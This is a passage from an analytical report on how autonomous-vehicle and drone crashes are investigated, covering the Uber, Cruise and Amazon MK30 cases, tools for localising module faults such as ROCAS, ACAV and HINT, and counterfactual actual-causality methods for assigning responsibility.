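Uber supplied most of this evidence. According to the NTSB, the company gave investigators a data summary and, at their request, a playback of the sensor recordings. The group that handled this part of the inquiry consisted of an NTSB investigator, the chief of staff of Uber's self-driving division and a technical adviser from Volvo. Company representatives like these know the system best, but their employers also have the most to lose from the findings.

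Volvo's own control modules provided an independent check on Uber's record of the car's motion. They held between 8 and 15 seconds of data, and NTSB found that the two records agreed. The modules held no data on labels or forecasts, so the investigators had no second source for those.

The modules also recorded that the driver's seat belt had tightened 1.7 seconds after the impact, although no airbag had fired. Investigators traced this to a function that detects a car leaving the road. Judging by the timing, the car's second contact with the woman probably triggered it, rather than the first. Marks on the bumper from both bicycle tyres and scrapes on the spoiler from the rear sprocket helped investigators establish the bicycle's orientation when the car hit it.

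Visibility was harder to settle because the dashcam video showed a much darker street than a person would have seen. In the video, the woman emerges from darkness only about two seconds before impact, which makes it look as if no human driver could have done much. Four nights later, under the same lighting, police placed an officer of similar height and in similar clothing along her probable path, with a bicycle, and drove the same SUV slowly toward the site. The officer at the wheel could see the figure from 637 feet (194 metres). Investigators also worked out the sight lines and found nothing blocking the operator's view from the moment of first detection.

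The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and begin to brake. This estimate seems low. The board appears to have compared the 2.1 seconds needed for a full stop with the time left before impact, but a braking car covers less distance in that time than one travelling at constant speed. At the braking level that police tests supported, the SUV needed about 21 metres to stop, and it was still that far from the point of impact a little over a second before the collision.

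### What the log could not show about the company

The timeline so far explains what the software did, but not why a car with these limits was on a public road with nothing else to catch its mistakes.

Volvo had fitted the SUV with its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians. Both switched off whenever Uber's software took over, because the two sets of radar used the same frequencies and the brake module had no way to rank competing commands. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's walk, and its standard system avoided her in 17 of them. In the other three it hit her at under 10 mph (16 km/h). The simulation assumed ideal sensors, which overstates how well the system would perform. But in a closed-course test by the British safety firm Thatcham Research, using a dummy with a bicycle, the car also either missed the dummy or hit it at a much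 lower speed.

The other safeguard was the operator. In-car video shows the operator looking down toward the bottom of the centre console for 34 percent of the time the car was moving. A phone there was streaming a television programme. The operator reported to investigators having attended to the system's tablet just before the crash, but the tablet's log contained no interaction for the last 19 minutes.

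Uber could have noticed this kind of behaviour because it filmed its operators, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings. About five months before the crash, the company had also removed the second person from its test cars. Uber also knew that people crossed the road mid-block. Its cars had driven the route some 50,000 times, operators had reported such crossings, and the company trained operators to handle them. However, the software had no goal for a pedestrian crossing mid-block.

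The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road. It listed several contributing factors, including Uber's weak risk assessment, poor oversight of operators and lack of measures against automation complacency (the drop in attention that comes from watching a system that seldom fails). It also listed the pedestrian's impaired decision to cross and Arizona's thin supervision of testing. That ordering is open to question, because the board itself says of monitoring automation that "humans are very poor at this task", so Uber should have planned for such a lapse.

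Uber later ran the recorded sensor data through newer software and reported that it would have classified the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before impact, at 88 metres, and braked in time. This was the company's own test, and it is weak evidence of which rule mattered most because Uber had changed many things at once.

### San Francisco: a frontal collision classified as a side impact

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in a Nissan struck a woman who had entered a San Francisco crosswalk against the signal. The blow threw her into the next lane, in front of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, and then drove on for about 20 feet (6 metres) with her underneath.

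Exponent, which Cruise hired, inspected the car, interviewed engineers and spent several days going through the recorded perception, prediction and planning data frame by frame. Its timeline runs from before the Nissan's collision to the final stop:

| Seconds from contact | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the woman at 35 km/h; the Cruise car is doing 28 km/h |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane, 6.5 metres ahead |
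| −0.3 | The software labels her correctly for the last time |
| −0.25 | Braking and steering commands begin, at 31 km/h |
| 0 | The front bumper hits her at 30 km/h; the software registers a side impact |
| 1.78 | The car comes to a stop |
| 1.83 | It moves off again to pull over, reaching 12 km/h |
| 5.8 | A mismatch in wheel rotation triggers a fault response |
| 8.8 | The car stops for good |

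The side-impact error arose because the software located collisions by checking where tracked objects had been just before a jolt. At that point, only one of the woman's legs was in the lidar's view, raised and bent toward the neighbouring lane, so the software tracked her as beside the car instead of in front of it. A frontal collision would have called for an emergency stop. The software classed a side collision as less severe, and the prescribed response was to pull over into the outermost lane.

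The car was already in the outermost lane when it stopped, so even this response should have left it where it was. But the map had the wrong label for the lane's edge, and the software did not accept the spot as a valid place to stop. Exponent names the side-impact error as the root cause of the second movement and the map error as a contributing factor. Correcting either error would probably have prevented the second movement.

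Unlike in Tempe, the unstable labels did not affect what happened after the impact. Cruise's collision software treated everything other than a motor vehicle as a vulnerable road user, so an unidentified object got the same response as a pedestrian. The problem was locating the woman. A side camera had her feet and lower legs in view throughout the dragging, and the software briefly detected them but neither classified nor tracked them. The car stopped because one rear wheel had turned by a different amount from the others, which the software treated as a loss of driving capability. Koopman notes that the car might otherwise have continued for up to 100 feet.

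Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to the incident. Koopman replies that this only shows the need to look for "functional insufficiencies", a safety-engineering term for designs that fall short although nothing has broken. The system involved in the Tempe crash also fits this description.

### Where Koopman departs from Exponent

Exponent concluded that the first impact may have been unavoidable, even if the car had reacted to the Nissan's collision. That is hard to reconcile with its own calculation. Allowing for brake delay, a command to brake 0.78 seconds before contact would have stopped the car before it hit the woman. She landed in the lane at that moment, so a car that waited for her to land would have had no time to compute anything, but one that reacted to the collision would have had two more seconds. A typical human driver could not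 have stopped in time, since people need 1.1 to 1.6 seconds just to respond to a hazard they expect.

The software had the information it needed to respond earlier. The paths it predicted for the Nissan and the pedestrian were consistent with a collision between them, but the planner checked only whether either path would cross the Cruise vehicle's. Koopman reports that Cruise staff called the scenario an "insane hypothetical" and objects that it happened.

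Koopman also examines the 2.6 seconds the woman spent crossing the Cruise car's own lane before she reached the Nissan's. In that time the car accelerated from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph because it correctly predicted that she would be out of its lane when it arrived. Koopman argues that the acceleration may still have broken a California rule that requires drivers to slow down, or take other necessary action, for people in crosswalks, and that it left less time to react to surprises.

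His strongest objection is that the car began to pull over a twentieth of a second after its first stop, before anyone in the remote-assistance centre could look. It had just hit something that it was treating as a vulnerable road user. Remote-assistance workers connected within about five seconds, but the dragging had already begun. Exponent itself concedes that an attentive human driver would not have driven on without investigating.

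One of Koopman's corrections is less well supported. He says the woman was at least partly on the Cruise car's bonnet before it ran her over, citing a remote-assistance worker's account. That account comes from interview notes made more than a week later. According to Exponent's video analysis, she tumbled across the Nissan's bonnet and roof and was face down on the road before the Cruise car made contact with her. The worker may have confused the two cars.

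### What Cruise told regulators

The first video to reach Cruise staff that night was 14 seconds long and ended before the pullover. It proved that the Nissan had struck first, which early news reports had left out, and senior managers concentrated on correcting those reports. At 12:16 a.m. the communications team drafted a line for journalists stating that the car had come to a complete stop immediately after the impact. Quinn Emanuel found that the team did not yet know this was wrong.

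Evidence to the contrary already existed. A contractor at the scene had seen blood two to three car lengths from where the car stood, and photographed a trail leading to it. More than 100 photos and videos were in the company's incident database by 2:23 a.m. A timeline needs to be checked against physical evidence like this, but nobody seems to have done so. A systems engineer instead worked out the second movement from remote-assistance data, and told colleagues at 3:45 a.m.

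More than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging by the time the company met officials later that day. According to Quinn Emanuel, Cruise meant to play a full 45-second video in each meeting and let it "speak for itself", so its staff did not bring up the dragging. A poor internet connection probably kept officials in three meetings from seeing the video properly, but city transport, police and fire officials saw it and discussed the dragging with Cruise. The California Department of Motor Vehicles said it learned of the dragging only later, from another agency. On 24 October the department suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars.

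Cruise's required one-day and ten-day written reports to NHTSA also omitted the dragging. It appeared only in the thirty-day report, alongside a recall of 950 vehicles. Quinn Emanuel attributed the first omission to a paralegal working with little oversight. Koopman points out that internal messages in the firm's review show the deputy general counsel and the communications director approving the incomplete text.

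The law firm found poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but no proof that anyone had set out to mislead them. That finding deserves some caution because Cruise and General Motors were the firm's clients, and the firm interviewed nobody at the agencies and could not establish which video Cruise had shown the Department of Motor Vehicles. Koopman advises readers to assume that both reports put the company in the best possible light. He argues that this failure of communication, more than the crash, shut the service down. The chief executive resigned, and Cruise cut 24 percent of its workforce.

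A recording can also stop too early to capture the whole incident. The new UN rules require seven seconds of images after a trigger. In this crash, those images would have included the start of the dragging and most of its length, but not the final stop at 8.8 seconds.

### Two drones that switched off in the air

There are fewer public records of this kind outside road traffic. In November 2026 an Amazon delivery drone hit power lines and a garage near Detroit, and federal regulators opened an investigation (Betz, 2026, *Amazon delivery drone crashes onto garage after hitting cable*). Two earlier crashes have gone through a full investigation.

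On 16 December 2024, Amazon was testing its MK30 drone at Pendleton, Oregon. One aircraft cut power to all six propellers at 217 feet (66 metres) and fell to the ground. Four minutes later, a second did the same at 183 feet. Claims Journal's *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025), a Bloomberg story based on safety-board documents, reports that faulty lidar readings led the software to register a landing and shut down the motors.

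The rule to shut down the motors after landing is sensible, and the software applied it correctly, but the altitude reading was false. An object falling from 66 metres reaches the ground in under four seconds, so there was little chance of recovery. Two identical failures four minutes apart suggest a cause that both aircraft shared, rather than a damaged sensor on one drone. According to the copy of the board's record in RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30*, the probable cause was an improper altitude indication "from a recent software update".

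Accounts differ on what triggered the error. Claims Journal reports that the update had made the lidar more prone to errors in rain. Flying's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas* says that the board's final report recorded no rain in the area that day. The two accounts of the weather at Pendleton can't both be right, though the statement of probable cause cites the update and doesn't mention rain. An investigator would want the raw lidar returns from both flights, since water droplets and a software error should leave different patterns.

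As in Tempe, the company had earlier removed an independent safeguard. According to Unmanned Airspace's *Amazon responds to media as NTSB releases findings from Oregon drone crashes*, previous Amazon drones had "squat switches", metal prongs that physically confirmed a landing, but the MK30 did not. With such a switch, a false altitude reading alone would not necessarily have stopped the motors. The US Federal Aviation Administration approved changes to the drone's altitude sensing in March 2025. Amazon told DroneXL that it now used "multiple sensor inputs" to rule out accidents from a single bad lidar reading, but did not describe how they work together (*why amazon mk30 drones crashed sensor issues exposed*, 2025).

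## Which part of a modular system failed?

The timelines from Tempe and San Francisco each contain several wrong outputs, and an engineer can't tell from a timeline alone which one to fix. Each module works from the output of earlier modules, so one early mistake can make everything after it look wrong. Since 2024, researchers have built tools meant to identify the responsible module from recorded messages. Others have tried to identify it from written crash reports, with much weaker results.

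### Inherited, tolerated and combined errors

In the crash with the man carrying the cardboard box, the prediction and planning modules went wrong only because the classifier had mislabelled him. *MoDitector* (2025) is a method for generating tests that make a chosen module fail. To avoid counting upstream errors as planning failures, it checks the planned path against the objects that upstream modules reported, not against their true positions in the simulator.

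Many errors never affect the car's movement because a later module compensates for them. For example, a bounding box may vanish for one frame, or a distance may be off by half a metre. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that re-planning can compensate for perception errors, so the number of errors is a poor guide to their consequences. *SoK* (2025), an analysis of how sensor attacks disrupt autonomous vehicles, maps the routes by which errors spread. It omits or qualifies routes where later modules would probably correct the error, and separately marks errors that require several upstream conditions at once.

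A failure is hardest to assign to one module when it requires several conditions. Suppose the planner starts braking when it believes the man is 23 metres away. The car needs 18 metres to stop, which leaves a margin of 5. If perception places him 3 metres too far away, the car still stops 2 metres short. If perception is right but the brakes slow the car at only 3.4 m/s² instead of 4 m/s², it stops 1.8 metres short. With both errors, the car hits him at about 10 km/h, and correcting either one would have prevented the collision.

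*From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (Seegers, Kneissl and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar incident involving a driverless Volvo mining truck. The truck briefly exceeded a reduced speed limit. Another component searched for terrain the truck must not enter, but only below a certain speed. The brief excess speed switched off this search, so the truck did not detect the edge of a ramp, and in some repeated runs it drove onto that edge. The person who filed the incident ticket blamed the speed control for lacking hysteresis, a gap between the switch-on and switch-off values that stops a system from flickering between two states. Engineers added hysteresis to the switch for the terrain search instead.

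Shaw, Pennada and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Systematic Mapping Study on the Debugging of Autonomous Driving Systems* that each module may run thousands of times in one simulated drive, and that its outputs affect what the sensors register next. This makes the failed module even harder to find. A common debugging method for ordinary software compares the code that runs in passing tests with the code that runs in failing ones. It works poorly here because the same modules run repeatedly within a single drive, and it is hard to define which runs passed and which failed.

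### ROCAS: changing the street, then the software

*ROCAS* (Feng, Ye and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool that reruns a crash in simulation, changing first the surroundings and then the software's settings. Its main example involves LAV, an open-source driving system that won a 2021 competition. While driving through a roundabout, LAV stops abruptly for no apparent reason, which could cause a rear-end collision. One of its networks takes a telephoto image and outputs a probability that the car should brake, and LAV brakes fully whenever this probability exceeds 0.1. The probability is normally close to zero when no red light is in view, but a red truck ahead, seen from a particular angle, looks enough like a red light to raise it to about 0.2.

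ROCAS first replays the crash from the recorded positions of the car and everything around it. It then keeps the software unchanged and alters the surroundings until the crash no longer happens. It can alter other vehicles' speed, position, model or colour, as well as traffic lights, buildings and weather. The search favours a few small changes to things close to the car and in front of it. It also penalises changes to how other road users move, since freezing all traffic would prevent the crash without explaining it. In the roundabout, removing the red truck is enough to prevent the crash.

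The tool now has two nearly identical runs, one with the crash and one without. For each communication channel between modules, it measures how much the messages differ across the two runs. Two simulated runs never match exactly, so it treats the differences in the first few seconds as noise and looks for the moment when the differences change markedly. Then it works backwards from the control commands to find the module that deviated first.

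Feng and colleagues report the timing of a crash in which Apollo, the driving software of the Chinese company Baidu, mistook a slowly moving car for a stationary one. The prediction messages diverged at 4.5 seconds, the planning messages at 7.0 and the control messages at 7.1, when the crash occurred. ROCAS therefore identified prediction as the module that failed. Messages about the car's own motion had diverged even earlier, at 1.5 seconds, but the tool ignores any link between modules with a gap of more than three seconds, a limit the researchers chose because it is a common reaction time in driving. The result depends on that choice. If the prediction messages had diverged at 3.9 seconds instead of 4.5, ROCAS would have identified planning under the same rule.

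Finally, ROCAS searches the settings of the module it has identified for the smallest change that prevents the crash. The car must still drive as it did originally until shortly before the crash, because a change that kept the car parked would also prevent it. Apollo has 1,114 settings, and limiting the search to one module cuts that number by about 86 percent on average. Without that limit, the search found nothing in 12 hours. The table gives five of the results.

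| Crash | Change to the surroundings that prevents it | Module named | Change to a setting that prevents it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow car treated as stationary | Car moves at 1.2 m/s, not 0.98 | Prediction | Speed below which an object counts as still: 0.99 to 0.50 |
| Red truck treated as a red light | Truck removed | Perception | Braking threshold: 0.10 to 0.20 |
| Wrong traffic light obeyed | Light green, not red | Perception | Braking threshold: 0.10 to 0.90 |
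| Failure to yield to a car turning left | Car moves at 4 m/s, not 6 | Planning | Yield distance: 5 to 2 |
| Collision with a truck sliding on a wet road | Truck turned by 10 degrees | Planning | Safety buffer: 0.1 to 1.0 |

Feng and colleagues tested ROCAS on 144 simulated crashes of 12 kinds, taken from earlier research. Three kinds account for 116 of the crashes, so the test was narrower than it looks. ROCAS found a setting responsible for the crash in ten of the 12 kinds. In one of the remaining two, other vehicles ran into the stationary car from the side or behind. In the other, the car had no possible route to its destination and wandered off the road. The software had no function for either situation, so no setting could have helped.

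### A setting that prevents the crash may not be the fault

The sliding truck shows why a person still has to read the code. ROCAS reported the safety buffer because widening it prevented the collision. But when Feng and colleagues looked at how Apollo used the buffer, they found that the code treated the truck as pointing along its path. The truck was skidding at an angle, so its body stuck out into the car's lane. When they made the code use the truck's real angle, the car stopped and waited. Widening the buffer would have hidden this mistake and might have made the car stop for vehicles at a safe distance.

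The yield distance, which sets how far back the car plans to stop when it gives way, could also mislead an engineer because a larger value seems safer. The crash still happened at 10 and disappeared only at 2. At the larger values, the planned stopping point was too close for the car to stop in time, so the planner did not plan to yield at all.

A braking threshold of 0.90 is more worrying, because the car then brakes for a red light only when the network is at least 90 percent sure. Feng and colleagues ran 200 regression tests, in which every changed configuration completed more missions than the original. But they built those tests by slightly varying the original runs, so the tests provide little evidence about how the car would treat ordinary red lights elsewhere.

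Which module is identified as the cause can also depend on who divided the system into modules. LAV doesn't send messages between modules the way Apollo does, so Feng and colleagues read its code and separated the modules by hand, which took two hours. They list the braking threshold under perception, but the code checks it after the controller has computed the steering and brakes, so another engineer could reasonably have counted it as control.

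### ACAV: working from the recording alone

*ACAV* (Sun, Poskitt and colleagues, 2024) analyses a crash recording without running the software again. It first shortens the recording. To do this, it divides the recording into frames of 0.08 seconds and describes each one by the map, the nearby road users and the car's current plan. It then groups similar frames into segments and drops those in which almost nothing relevant happens, such as driving on an empty road. In tests on 110 crashes, this removed 62 percent of the frames before the crash but kept 94 percent of the safety-critical ones. Keeping only the last eight seconds removed 54 percent of the frames and kept 83 percent of the safety-critical ones.

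Next, the tool applies rules drawn from California's traffic law and driver's handbook to mark risky moments, such as a decision to overtake at a junction. For each one, it draws a graph with time on the horizontal axis and distance along the planned path on the vertical axis. The car's plan is a line, and every other road user is a block showing which stretch of the path they will occupy and when. The tool draws the blocks twice, once from the car's predictions and once from the rest of the recording. If the line misses the predicted blocks but runs through a real one, the prediction was wrong. If the predictions were good and the line still hits a block, planning was at fault. If the plan was clear of every block but the car didn't follow it, the tool reports a loss of control.

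For the man with the box, the real block begins two seconds ahead and 36 metres along the path. The car's own graph has no block there because the car expected him to stay beside the road. ACAV would therefore report a prediction error, although the fault was in the label. ACAV's five categories cover two kinds of prediction error, two kinds of planning error and loss of control, but not perception errors.

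Sun and colleagues report that ACAV found at least one causal event in 103 of the 110 recordings, and that the other seven crashes were minor scrapes. The count is less impressive than it looks, because every crash took place in simulated rain or snow and ACAV reported a loss of control in all 103, so that label can't help an engineer tell those crashes apart. The other four categories are more informative. For example, unsafe motion planning appeared 67 times and wrong trajectory prediction 51 times.

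A second test provides better evidence because Sun and colleagues knew the right answers. They put eight faults into Apollo and collected 1,206 crashes. ACAV's accuracy was 96 percent for prediction faults and 86 percent for planning faults. Planning faults were harder to identify because they often set off two or three related events together. For instance, a rash decision to overtake on a wet road requires high speed, which leads to a skid. ACAV treats the event that clearly lasts longest as the main cause. This rule is convenient but hard to defend in general, because a single wrong decision can take a tenth of a second.

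The method also relies partly on hindsight, because it compares a prediction with what the other road user later did. A sensible prediction therefore counts as wrong if a cyclist swerves without warning. An engineer would have to check whether the available data could have supported a correct prediction.

### Later tools

Several later tools again rely on simulation. Wan, Huai and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Automated Driving Violation Cause Analysis in Scenario-Based Testing*, replace components of the driving system with idealised substitutes and observe whether the violation still occurs. On a set of real bugs and injected faults, they identified the right component every time and the right message in more than 98 percent of cases. But the method needs true values from the simulator, which nobody has for a crash on a real street. *ADSDx* (2025), a diagnosis tool from Fudan University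 and ShanghaiTech University whose code is available, also relies on repeated simulation and true values.

*Hierarchical Fault Localization for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents HINT, a tool that avoids reruns and accounts for inherited errors. HINT uses language models to propose possible faults and check them against the recording. It then classifies each abnormal output as the source of the failure, a consequence of an earlier error, an attempt to compensate for one, or a coincidence. In one real Apollo bug, the car refused to overtake a nearly stationary vehicle despite having enough room. The planner appeared overcautious because it was responding to a forecast that the other vehicle would get in the way. The mistake was in a filter inside the prediction module, which has more than 29,000 lines of code.

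HINT identified the right module for eight of nine real Apollo bugs. Given only the failure, it placed the faulty section of code among its top five candidates for seven of the nine. Claude Code, a general coding assistant, did so for five, using the same records and documents. Zheng and colleagues assume that each failure has one dominant faulty module, which rules out combined errors like those of the mining truck. Their test set also contains no perception faults.

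The Volvo study is more realistic because it covers 12 incidents that engineers had already investigated and fixed. Seegers and colleagues had several language-model agents examine each vehicle recording separately, using different methods. They showed the ticket writer's theory to only one agent so that it couldn't sway the rest. The system's top three explanations included the right module in 11 cases and the right file in 10. A single agent with the same model and tools found the right module in 9 cases and the right file in 8. All three of that agent's explanations followed the ticket writer's mistaken theory about the ramp, whereas the group found the real cause but ranked it third.

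Finding the right file was easier than explaining the failure. Two Volvo engineers who knew the actual fixes judged the explanations. One accepted at least one of the top three explanations in 9 cases, the other in only 4. In three cases, the tool pointed to a file or module that the fix had changed, but both engineers rejected its explanation of what had gone wrong there. Seegers and colleagues warn that their tool looks for anomalies, so it can miss a cause that leaves none, such as a message that never arrived.

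### What written crash reports can support

Most people outside the company have no access to module messages and must work from the reports that companies file with regulators. Many earlier studies counted the categories on California's forms, such as the type of collision. *CRASH* (Silva, Yasmin and Shoker, 2026) used a language model to read the written accounts as well, in 2,168 reports filed with NHTSA between 2021 and 2025. The model classified each report by whether the automated vehicle had contributed to the crash, whether it had responded late, what the primary cause was, and which subsystem had failed.

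The model attributed 1,497 incidents, or 69 percent, to the driving system and 1,245 of those to perception. Silva and colleagues' own evaluation gives good reason to doubt the implication that perception is by far the weakest part of these vehicles. Five researchers from their group reviewed 50 of the cases, with two reviewers for each. The table compares the model's scores with those of two crude methods: always giving the most common answer, and searching the text for keywords.

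| Question | Language model | Most common answer | Keywords |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the vehicle contribute? | 86% | 54% | 48% |
| Did it respond late? | 84% | 34% | 46% |
| What was the primary cause? | 76% | 42% | 44% |
| Which subsystem failed? | 46% | 22% | 18% |

The scoring was lenient. An answer counted as correct if either of its two reviewers accepted it, and the reviewers agreed only 53 to 67 percent of the time. They also judged the model's answers instead of writing their own, which makes a plausible answer easier to accept. Since all five reviewers came from the research group that built the tool, the 86 percent is best read as an upper estimate. The comparison with the crude methods is still useful because it shows that the model was picking up more than keywords.

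Even on these terms, the model named the failed subsystem correctly less than half the time. In up to 68 percent of cases, the reviewers found too little information to identify it. The reports often left out the timing, the behaviour of the sensors and the software's internal decisions, so a better language model wouldn't solve the problem. For example, a report that the car braked late and struck a pedestrian is equally consistent with a wrong label, a bad forecast, a slow planner or weak brakes.

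The count of 1,245 perception failures therefore mostly shows which answer the model tends to give when the report doesn't establish which part failed. By contrast, *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) found that planners such as UniAD had failed to detect the object in 11 to 21 percent of their collisions and had detected it in 71 to 85 percent. These systems differ from the ones in NHTSA's files, and a detected object may still have the wrong label or position. But researchers could check what these planners had detected by reading their intermediate outputs, which readers of a crash report usually can't do.

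The choice of reports matters too. NHTSA's files held 7,892 entries, and Silva and colleagues removed those with incomplete or redacted accounts. This left 1,764 of the 1,790 reports on automated driving systems but only 352 of the 2,582 on driver assistance. Waymo's Jaguar cars make up 47 percent of the remaining reports. The companies also write these accounts themselves, and careful reading cannot recover what they leave out, such as the dragging in Cruise's first reports.

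Module messages record the inputs and outputs of each module with times, which these reports lack. An investigator can use them to tell whether a module introduced an error or received it from an earlier module. Narratives are still useful for spotting patterns across thousands of crashes, such as the rear-end collisions that make up about half of this collection. They can help investigators decide which crashes to examine more closely, but they seldom help identify which module to repair.

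### When every module did its job

Even with complete messages, the search for a faulty module can miss a fault in the requirements, the written decisions about what each module should do. In Tempe, for example, the one-second delay before emergency braking worked as Uber's engineers intended. HINT finds faulty code by comparing the design documents with what the code does, so if the documents specify the wrong behavior and the code implements it correctly, there is no mismatch to find. ROCAS has a related limit, because it can only change settings that already exist.

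LAV's braking threshold raises the same problem. The network gave a red truck a 20 percent chance of being a reason to brake, which is not an outrageous mistake, and the car stopped because someone had set the threshold at 10 percent. A low threshold causes needless stops and a high one risks running red lights, so the developers need to decide how much of each risk to accept. If investigators name perception as the faulty module, they leave that decision unexamined.

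The same could be true of the man with the box. Suppose the log shows that the tracker measured him moving towards the lane at walking pace, but the prediction module followed its specification and relied on the label instead. An inquiry that blames the classifier will probably recommend training it on more pictures of people carrying boxes. But unless someone also changes the specification, which let a label overrule a measured speed, the car may make the same forecast for the next person it mislabels.

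## What would have had to be different for the crash not to happen?

Adding training pictures or correcting the specification would be worth the effort only if it would have changed what happened to the man with the box. To find out, investigators need a counterfactual, a statement of what would have happened if something specific had been different. They usually get one by changing something in a simulation of the crash and running it again. Before trusting the result, they have to account for two problems, which are that one cause can hide the effect of another and that the simulation can differ from the real street.

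### Two causes that hide each other

Under the but-for test, one event caused another if both happened and the second would not have happened without the first. The late label passes this test, because the car would have stopped 6 metres short if the right label had come a second sooner. *Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Actual Causality* (Elimelech, Yaacov and colleagues, 2026) traces the modern version of the test to the philosopher David Lewis and gives a standard case in which it fails. Two arsonists each drop a lit match in a forest, and either match alone is enough to start the fire. The forest would still have burned if only one of them had dropped a match, so under the but-for test neither arsonist caused the fire.

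Machines can fail in the same way. Suppose the label came late and a stuck valve also kept the brakes from working at all. If an engineer corrects only the label, the car still can't brake, and if she repairs only the valve, it brakes too late. Because neither repair alone prevents the collision, an engineer who tests them one at a time may wrongly conclude that neither fault contributed to it.

Actual causality, the theory of what caused one particular past event, handles such cases by letting several factors form a cause together. In the version used by Yaacov, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Analysis of Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Continuous Inputs*, a set of factors is an actual cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

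1. The factors were present and the outcome occurred.
2. Changing those factors, and nothing else, changes the outcome.
3. No smaller part of the set would be enough to do so.

The two matches together meet all three conditions. By convention, each match also counts as a cause because it belongs to a set that meets them.

A sufficient explanation instead starts from an empty scene. It is a set of factors that reproduces the outcome when everything else is absent, but no longer does so if any factor is removed. A factor's degree of responsibility is one divided by the size of the smallest actual cause that contains it, or zero if there is none. Each arsonist's degree of responsibility is therefore 1/2. The term reflects only how many things would have to change together and has no moral or legal meaning here.

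A car on a track with three obstacles shows how these definitions differ. The car swerves left if it detects obstacle A or B, and then hits obstacle C. If C is missing, the car still swerves and hits the barrier behind where C would have been. If both A and B are missing, the car drives straight and passes C safely.

| Obstacles present | Result |
|---|---|
| A, B and C | Hits C |
| A and C | Hits C |
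| B and C | Hits C |
| A and B | Hits the barrier |
| Only A, or only B | Hits the barrier |
| Only C, or none | Passes safely |

In the original crash, all three obstacles were present and the car hit C. Removing C alone prevents the crash, so C is an actual cause by itself and has a responsibility of 1. Removing only A or only B does not prevent it, because the other still makes the car swerve. Removing both does, so A and B together form a second actual cause, and each has a responsibility of 1/2. There are two sufficient explanations, A with C and B with C.

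A but-for test applied to one obstacle at a time would have identified only C as a cause. An engineer who relied on that result would remove C from the track, and the next car would hit the barrier.

### Removing obstacles and running the crash again

Elimelech and colleagues apply these definitions to a simulated car on a track scattered with round obstacles. A neural network drives the car using lidar scans. They treat the network as a black box, so the same procedure would also work on a modular system. For each crash, they rerun the controller with every combination of the original obstacles and keep the smallest set that reproduces the same kind of crash.

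In this method, an explanation can include only obstacles that the car had observed, because an obstacle near the end of the track can't have influenced a car that crashed near the start. The unseen obstacles stay in the simulation, since a car that no longer crashes early may drive on and hit one of them.

The three-obstacle track shows why "the same kind of crash" needs a definition. If every collision counted as the same, removing C would change nothing, because the car would hit the barrier instead. C would then have a responsibility of zero, although the car hit it, and A alone would be a sufficient explanation for a crash that never happened. Requiring an identical path would be too strict, because almost any change to the scene alters the path slightly. Elimelech and colleagues leave the definition to the user. In their example, two crashes are of the same kind if the car hits the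 same obstacle.

This choice is harder for a real collision. The late-braking car hit the man with the box at 25 km/h. If any contact with him counts as the same kind of crash, then a change that cuts the impact speed to 5 km/h doesn't count as preventing the crash, even though it might save his life.

Elimelech and colleagues tested the method on 32 crashes, eight each with 6, 9, 12 and 15 obstacles. Each additional observed obstacle doubles the number of combinations. With 15 obstacles on the track, the exhaustive search took a median of 1,152 simulation runs, and it would have taken 32,768 if the cars had observed all 15 before crashing.

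A guided search needed a median of 399 runs for the same crashes. It begins with 200 random removals and uses the results to estimate each obstacle's responsibility. It then starts from a track without the observed obstacles and puts them back in order of responsibility until the original crash recurs. Finally, it looks for a smaller set among the obstacles it has put back. It found a smallest explanation in every case, typically with three obstacles.

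The saving depends heavily on the settings. With 100 random removals instead of 200, the guided search took a median of 1,261 runs on the 15-obstacle tracks, more than the exhaustive search took. On tracks with six obstacles, the exhaustive search took only 64 runs. King's College London's announcement of the work, *Driverless cars are on the rise* (2026), describes a saving of "orders of magnitude". The closest result in the paper comes from a version that skips the final step, which took 109 runs on the 15-obstacle tracks, about a tenth as many as the exhaustive search. But its explanations on those tracks had a median of 9.5 obstacles instead of 3.

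### Moving an obstacle instead of removing it

Deleting an obstacle is a crude change. If moving a parked van by 20 centimetres would have prevented a crash, the van's position probably matters more than that of a lorry that would have had to move 10 metres. In an extension of this work, Yaacov and colleagues let obstacles move as well as disappear, and give more weight to small changes. They define distance-weighted responsibility as

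1 / (1 + d),

where d is the size of the smallest change that involves the obstacle and alters the outcome. An obstacle that needs only a nudge scores close to 1.

In one crash, removing any one of five obstacles would have prevented the collision, so all five had a responsibility of 1 under the older definition. Their distance-weighted scores were 0.90, 0.66, 0.55, 0.38 and 0.36. A score of 0.90 corresponds to a change of about 0.11 in the distance measure, and 0.36 to about 1.8. The three highest-scoring obstacles together formed the crash's only sufficient explanation.

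The crash happens without the other two obstacles on an otherwise empty track, yet removing either one from the full scene prevents it. Obstacles can cancel each other's effects: one may push the car off a dangerous line and another may push it back, so the second is necessary for the crash only while the first is there. The factors that were enough for a crash may therefore differ from those whose removal would have prevented it, and someone looking for a remedy needs to know the latter. Elimelech and colleagues acknowledge this and plan to study removals that prevent the failure.

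Yaacov and colleagues tested the new measure, distance-weighted responsibility, on 15 types of track in two simulators, LiteRacer and MetaDrive, with 100 crashes for each type and 10 to 14 obstacles. Searches guided by the new measure consistently needed fewer runs than searches guided by the older one. They also scored each ranking from 0 to 1 on how early it included all the obstacles in a complete explanation. The new ranking scored higher in 74 of 75 combinations of track type and obstacle count, and tied in the other. On one winding track with 12 obstacles, the score rose from 0.10 to 0.45.

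Every change in these results was a movement of an obstacle, so the size of a change could be measured by how far the obstacle moved. On a real street, an investigator would have to decide whether moving a van by a metre is a bigger change than slowing a car by 1 km/h. Reasonable investigators could disagree about this and rank the changes differently.

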